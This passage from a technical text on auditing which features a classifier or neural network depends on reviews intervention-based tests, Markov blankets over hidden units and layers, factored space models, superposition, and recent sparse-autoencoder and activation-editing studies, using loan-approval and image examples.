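As with the columns of a table, changing a feature directly can separate its effect from those of correlated features. Sani and colleagues describe two cases where this was possible. In one, researchers had photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet surgical markings, and the markings changed how likely a commercial classifier was to call a lesion cancerous. In the other, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When users crudely lightened the skin in the image, the label changed to "monocular".

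The Jena group has moved in the same direction. In their cauliflower study, Penzel and colleagues note that the 2020 test avoids interventions by relying on the order of events, so it cannot show how a prediction would change if the feature changed. They added plots of the model's output against each feature within each class, but a correlated feature can produce the same trend in these plots.

Penzel and Denzler replace the plots with interventions in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025). They give an image-editing model a text instruction, such as to change an animal's fur colour or the lighting of the background, and vary how strongly it applies the instruction. This produces a series of images in which the property changes gradually. They run the classifier on each and estimate the average size of the change in its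 output per unit of change in the property, which they call the expected property gradient magnitude. One simple estimate for K + 1 images is

(1/K) · Σ |f(xₖ₊₁) − f(xₖ)| / (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ),

where xₖ is the image edited with strength sₖ and the sum runs over the K steps.

Changing one feature alone corrects the main fault of testing a feature given only the label. If a classifier responds to background lighting but not to fur colour, changing only the fur leaves its output the same, even if dark animals usually appear in dark photographs. This method can also detect dependence on a feature that the label determines, such as the yellow lores, because the auditor can remove them from a bird that would always have them. The series of outputs shows whether the classifier responds and in which direction.

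The result now depends on the editing model. Its training images also contain dark animals in dark rooms, so an instruction to darken the fur might darken the background too. The classifier's response to the lighting would then look like a response to fur. The problem is worse for a property such as a lesion's symmetry, which is hard to change on its own. An auditor can measure the other named features before and after each edit and discard edits that change them, but this check cannot detect changes in features nobody has named.

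The method also explains one image at a time, so the auditor has to repeat the edits on a random sample of images to learn how common a response is.

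## Hidden units and entangled features

An auditor with full access to a neural network can record the output, or activation, of every hidden unit. Hidden units are arranged in layers between the network's input and its prediction. Listing all of them as columns of the audit table may address the problem of unlisted features, but it introduces another problem. Each unit is an exact function of the inputs, and such deterministic relations produce independences that the network's graph does not imply.

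### One hidden unit beside the inputs

Suppose the lender's model is a network that ignores the second bureau's record and first packs the other four columns into one hidden unit:

H = A + 2B + 4C + 8E.

Each of the 16 combinations of inputs gives H a different value between 0 and 15, so H is an invertible function of the inputs. The later layers approve an applicant when H is 3, 7, 11 or 15, the four values it takes when A = B = 1.

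If X stands for the four inputs together, the computation is the chain X → H → Ŷ. The graph implies that X and Ŷ are independent given H. H and Ŷ are also independent given X, because X determines H. The graph does not imply this second independence, since an arrow joins H to Ŷ, so the data violate faithfulness. Günther and colleagues use a chain of this kind to explain why the PC algorithm is unsound for deterministic data. Like FCI, PC removes the connection between two variables that it finds conditionally independent. Here it removes X–Ŷ after conditioning on H and H–Ŷ after conditioning on X, which leaves the prediction connected to nothing.

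Grow-Shrink and IAMB both return a valid boundary. Grow-Shrink returns {A, B} if H comes last in its order and {H} if H comes first. IAMB adds H first and returns {H}, because H alone removes all 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Testing each column given all the others discards all five, as it did with the two credit records. The answer {H} gives the auditor very little information, because H encodes home ownership and the coin flip as well as the two inputs that affect the decision.

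### Every layer is a blanket

In a plain feed-forward network, each layer takes input only from the layer before it, so the activations of any one layer determine the output. Once these are known, the inputs and other units add no information about the output. Every whole layer is therefore a Markov blanket of the output, and so is the full set of inputs. The final score alone is a Markov blanket of the predicted class.

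Parts of a layer can also be blankets. Suppose ten continuous inputs feed a first layer of 1,000 units, each of which applies an invertible function such as tanh to a randomly weighted sum. Almost certainly, any ten of these units determine all ten inputs, and therefore the prediction. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets of ten. Each unit is redundant given the other 999, so the one-at-a-time test would discard the entire layer.

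Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have connections that skip layers. Each position in the text has a running total, called the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. The residual stream after any layer is a blanket of the output if the auditor records it at every position. Recording only the last position is usually not enough, because later layers can still copy information from earlier positions.

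### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that no choice of graph can fix this. The paper's example has a vector, the vector's mean, and a third variable equal to the mean plus noise. Given either the vector or the mean, the other adds no information about the third variable, but together they are informative about it. As with the two credit records, the intersection property therefore fails, and no graph can represent these dependences and independences exactly.

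Their replacement describes the data as the result of independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable is a function of the factors, and its history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

The loan data without the second bureau have four factors, A, B, E and N, where N determines whether home ownership agrees with income. The history of home ownership is {A, N} and that of the decision is {A, B}. Both contain A, so the two variables are not structurally independent. To condition on income, the auditor recomputes the histories for each value of A. Among high-income applicants, home ownership depends only on N and the decision only on B. Among the rest, the decision is constant, so its history is empty. The histories do not overlap in either group, so home ownership and the decision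 are structurally independent given income.

Conditioning can also enlarge a history. Among declined applicants, income and credit record constrain each other, so the history of either one includes both factors.

The same method gives both independences in the chain. Once X is fixed, nothing is left to vary, so H and Ŷ both have empty histories. Fixing H likewise leaves X and Ŷ with empty histories.

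Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent for all possible probabilities of the factors. This requirement excludes the coincidental independences in a parity rule, which hold only when the inputs are balanced. Structural independence therefore has the composition property but not the intersection property.

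The theory correctly treats H and X as interchangeable, but it does not help the auditor choose between them. It places one variable before another if the first variable's history is a strict subset of the second's. X and H have the same history, so neither comes first, although the network computes H from X. The theorem also covers only finite, discrete variables. The auditor has to know the factors, because any distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, in which all variables that vary share one history.

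### More features than dimensions

A network can represent a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space instead of giving it its own unit. In superposition, the network uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, but the errors are small if few features are active at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small trained networks whose features formed regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra.

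The triangle is the simplest shape with three features. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to one another. If xᵢ is the strength of feature i, the activation is

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃.

The readout rᵢ = dᵢ · h measures how far the activation points in direction i. Each pair of directions has a dot product of −½, so r₁ = x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2, and r₂ and r₃ have the same form.

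| Active features | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three directions sum to zero, so the readouts do too, and any two of them determine the third. If the network's score equals r₁, then {r₁} and {r₂, r₃} are both Markov boundaries. Testing whether the score depends on each readout given the other two discards all three, even though the score equals r₁. In a tetrahedron, any three readouts determine the fourth, and in a pentagon, any two determine the other three.

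Many networks set negative readouts to zero, which weakens the relation. When the first two readouts are zero, the third can be 1 (only feature 3 is active) or 0 (no feature is active), so it is informative again.

*Toy Models of Superposition* warns that these shapes may be partly specific to the toy networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains them for toy networks that use all their capacity, where the features split into separate subspaces and form a balanced arrangement within each one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that correlated data can produce clusters and cycles instead, and that some quantities in language models lie along curves or take up several dimensions. The redundancy does not require a regular shape, since with 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, almost any 100 readouts determine the other 900.

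### Testing units in groups

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes several older search methods that handle deterministic relations by removing every variable that others determine, or by adding tests for information equivalence. Removal does not suit a network, because the inputs determine every hidden unit, so all the hidden units would be removed.

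Another approach is to test related variables together as a block. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) studies this for data such as sea temperatures over a region, where neighbouring grid points are nearly identical. In the paper's example, a vector has two components, one an exact function of the other, and both may affect a target. If the function is invertible, running PC on the separate components removes both connections to the target, whereas running it on the whole vector keeps the connection, because the vector is informative about the target.

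Nearly exact relations cause a similar problem in finite samples. Suppose a target depends on one grid point and has a correlation of 0.5 with it, while a neighbouring point has a correlation of 0.99 with the first. Given the neighbour, the partial correlation between the first point and the target is only 0.08. By the rough rule used earlier, detecting it takes about 600 records, compared with 16 for the original correlation. A block test does not have to separate the two points.

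Ninad and colleagues compared the block approach with simpler ones on simulated linear data. Averaging each vector worked worse when positive and negative effects were equally common, because the effects cancelled out. Keeping only the first principal component, the direction with the most variation, missed effects in other directions. Testing every component separately found more true connections but also more false ones, and took much longer. With the block approach, they found it difficult to combine few false positives with high power in small samples, even when the data were linear and normally distributed.

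For the three features in a plane, the auditor would test the plane's two coordinates as one block, given the rest of the layer. A positive result would show that something in the plane matters, but not which feature. The method also requires that no block is a function of the others. Whole layers fail this requirement, and groups within a layer can too. If the auditor divided the layer of 1,000 units into 100 blocks of ten, each block would determine all the inputs, so every block would be redundant given any other.

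### Adding noise

Adding noise makes deterministic relations inexact, but the resulting boundary depends on which columns the auditor adds it to. If the auditor adds noise to the recorded values of H after the network has run, the inputs still determine the decision and the recorded H does not, so the boundary is {A, B}. If the auditor adds noise to the recorded inputs, the boundary is {H}.

Noise in the records of the three readouts has the opposite effect from the one-at-a-time test. Suppose the score is r₁ and each readout is recorded with independent noise of the same size. The record of r₁ is then an imperfect measure of the score, and the negative of the sum of the other two records is a second one, with twice the noise variance. If the noise is small, the best estimate of the score gives these two measures weights of about 2/3 and 1/3, so all three readouts belong to the boundary.

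Noise inside the network is more useful. If the auditor adds it to H before the later layers run, H carries information that the inputs lack, and {H} becomes the only boundary. But the auditor can detect this only from decisions that the noise changes. Suppose the later layers round H to the nearest whole number and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model then refuses about 1.2% of the applicants it would have approved without the noise. Adding more noise would reduce the number of runs needed, but the auditor would then be studying a different network. Noise in the plane of the three features does not help, because the readouts still sum to zero.

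### Tests on attention and sparse features

Few studies run conditional-independence tests or causal discovery on activations, and most of the recent ones address questions other than the auditor's. One line of work uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in a text. In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) built a causal graph for each text from partial correlations between word representations in the deepest attention layer.

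In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) applied independence tests to networks trained on records of Othello and chess games. For each game, they converted the last layer's attention weights into a covariance matrix between moves and tested for independence at the 1% level. They then scored how clearly the p-values separated dependent moves from independent ones. Across 1,000 random Othello games, the average score was higher when the network's next move was legal than when it was illegal. This difference was significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves with both conditional and unconditional tests, but only at 20 moves with unconditional tests alone, so the conditional tests added information. However, the covariance matrix is derived from a single game's attention weights under an assumed linear model with independent noise, and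 the resulting graph relates moves to one another rather than hidden units to the prediction.

Other studies use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of features called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested 512 of the 32,768 latents for one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method, Model-X knockoffs, gives each latent a decoy that has the same relationships to the other latents but adds no information about the target. It selects a latent if the latent predicts the target better than its decoy by a large enough margin. Aiming for a false discovery rate of 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 latents.

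The target was the review's true sentiment, so a selected latent may not affect anything the model does. The 10% guarantee is also doubtful, because Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a normal distribution, while SAE latents are often exactly zero; one selected latent was active in only 5% of sentences. The method would fail completely if the inputs were exactly linearly related. For example, with the study's settings, the decoys for three readouts at 120° would be nearly identical to the originals, so no readout could clearly outperform its decoy.

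*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) describes a method closer to a blanket search. The method adds SAE features step by step, then tests whether the chosen features predict a treatment as well as the full set does. Here too, the target is a variable in the world rather than the network's output.

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learned graphs over 64 SAE features of GPT-2 Medium from 300 examples of each of three reasoning tests. The graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows. They checked the graphs by setting well-connected features to zero and comparing the effects with those of zeroing random features. The ratio of the two effects averaged 5.65, compared with 1.03 for random choices.

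However, they set the features to zero only in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2's activations. Zeroing a feature with many outgoing arrows in those equations has an effect by construction, while many random features have no outgoing arrows. All 64 features also come from the same layer, so GPT-2 does not compute one from another. Some of the dependence between them may come from the autoencoder, which keeps exactly 13 of 256 features active per example, so one feature can become active only if another becomes inactive.

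### Changing activations directly

An auditor who can add noise to a hidden unit can also set it to a chosen value. Suppose an applicant has A = B = 1 and C = E = 0, so that H = 3. If the auditor overwrites H with 2 and runs the later layers, the decision changes to a refusal, but it stays the same if the auditor changes the inputs while holding H at 3. The decision therefore depends directly on H and on the inputs only through H, which ordinary runs alone could not establish. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) notes more generally that only interventions can identify a deterministic variable, because its parents can replace it in any conditional distribution.

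Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a related result for activations. If F is the network's output as a function of its activations H, and Δ is an edit to them, the average effect of a small edit is approximately

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where ∇F is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. Ordinary runs show F only for activations that occur. If the average edit moves outside the span of the differences between those activations, then many functions fit all the data but give different values of α. In their simplest example, two activations are always equal and the output reads only the second. A regression on the first gives a slope of 1, but editing the first has no effect.

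They then tested SAE latents in four language models on eleven tasks, such as recalling capital cities. For each latent, they compared the change predicted by a regression on its readout with the effect calculated from gradients. They also removed latents one at a time and checked which method predicted the direction of the actual change.

| Model | Gradient effect as a share of the regression slope (median) | Correct direction, gradient | Correct direction, regression |
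|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The regression's scores fall below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. The regression uses only the last position in the text, and many latents are active only at earlier positions. Regressions that averaged over positions mostly fixed this problem but still overstated the effects. The comparison also used groups of at most 11 prompts, so the observed activations in a group spanned at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside them. More prompts would span more dimensions but could not separate two activations that are always equal.

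Computing gradients takes only one backward pass through the network, which gives the effect of a small change in each activation for that prompt. Gradients are less reliable for large changes. When Guo and colleagues moved a latent by about its largest observed activation, the gradient almost always correctly predicted the direction of the effect. At five times that distance, the effect per unit of change differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most latents. Large edits can also create activations that no input produces, just as changing one credit record creates an applicant whose records conflict.

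Interventions cannot separate features that share dimensions. Moving the activation one unit along d₁ raises r₁ by 1 but lowers r₂ and r₃ by 0.5 each. The auditor can hold r₂ fixed by moving the activation within the plane at right angles to d₂, but then r₃ falls by as much as r₁ rises. No edit changes one readout alone, so the auditor can only learn which directions in the plane affect the output.

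A latent may also fail to represent the feature that its direction suggests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and looked for latents whose directions matched those features almost exactly. Some matched latents never became active when their feature was present: 9% in a well-trained SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one. Removing such a latent changes nothing, even if the network relies on the feature. Before reporting that a network ignores a property, the auditor should check that the latent is active when the property is present.
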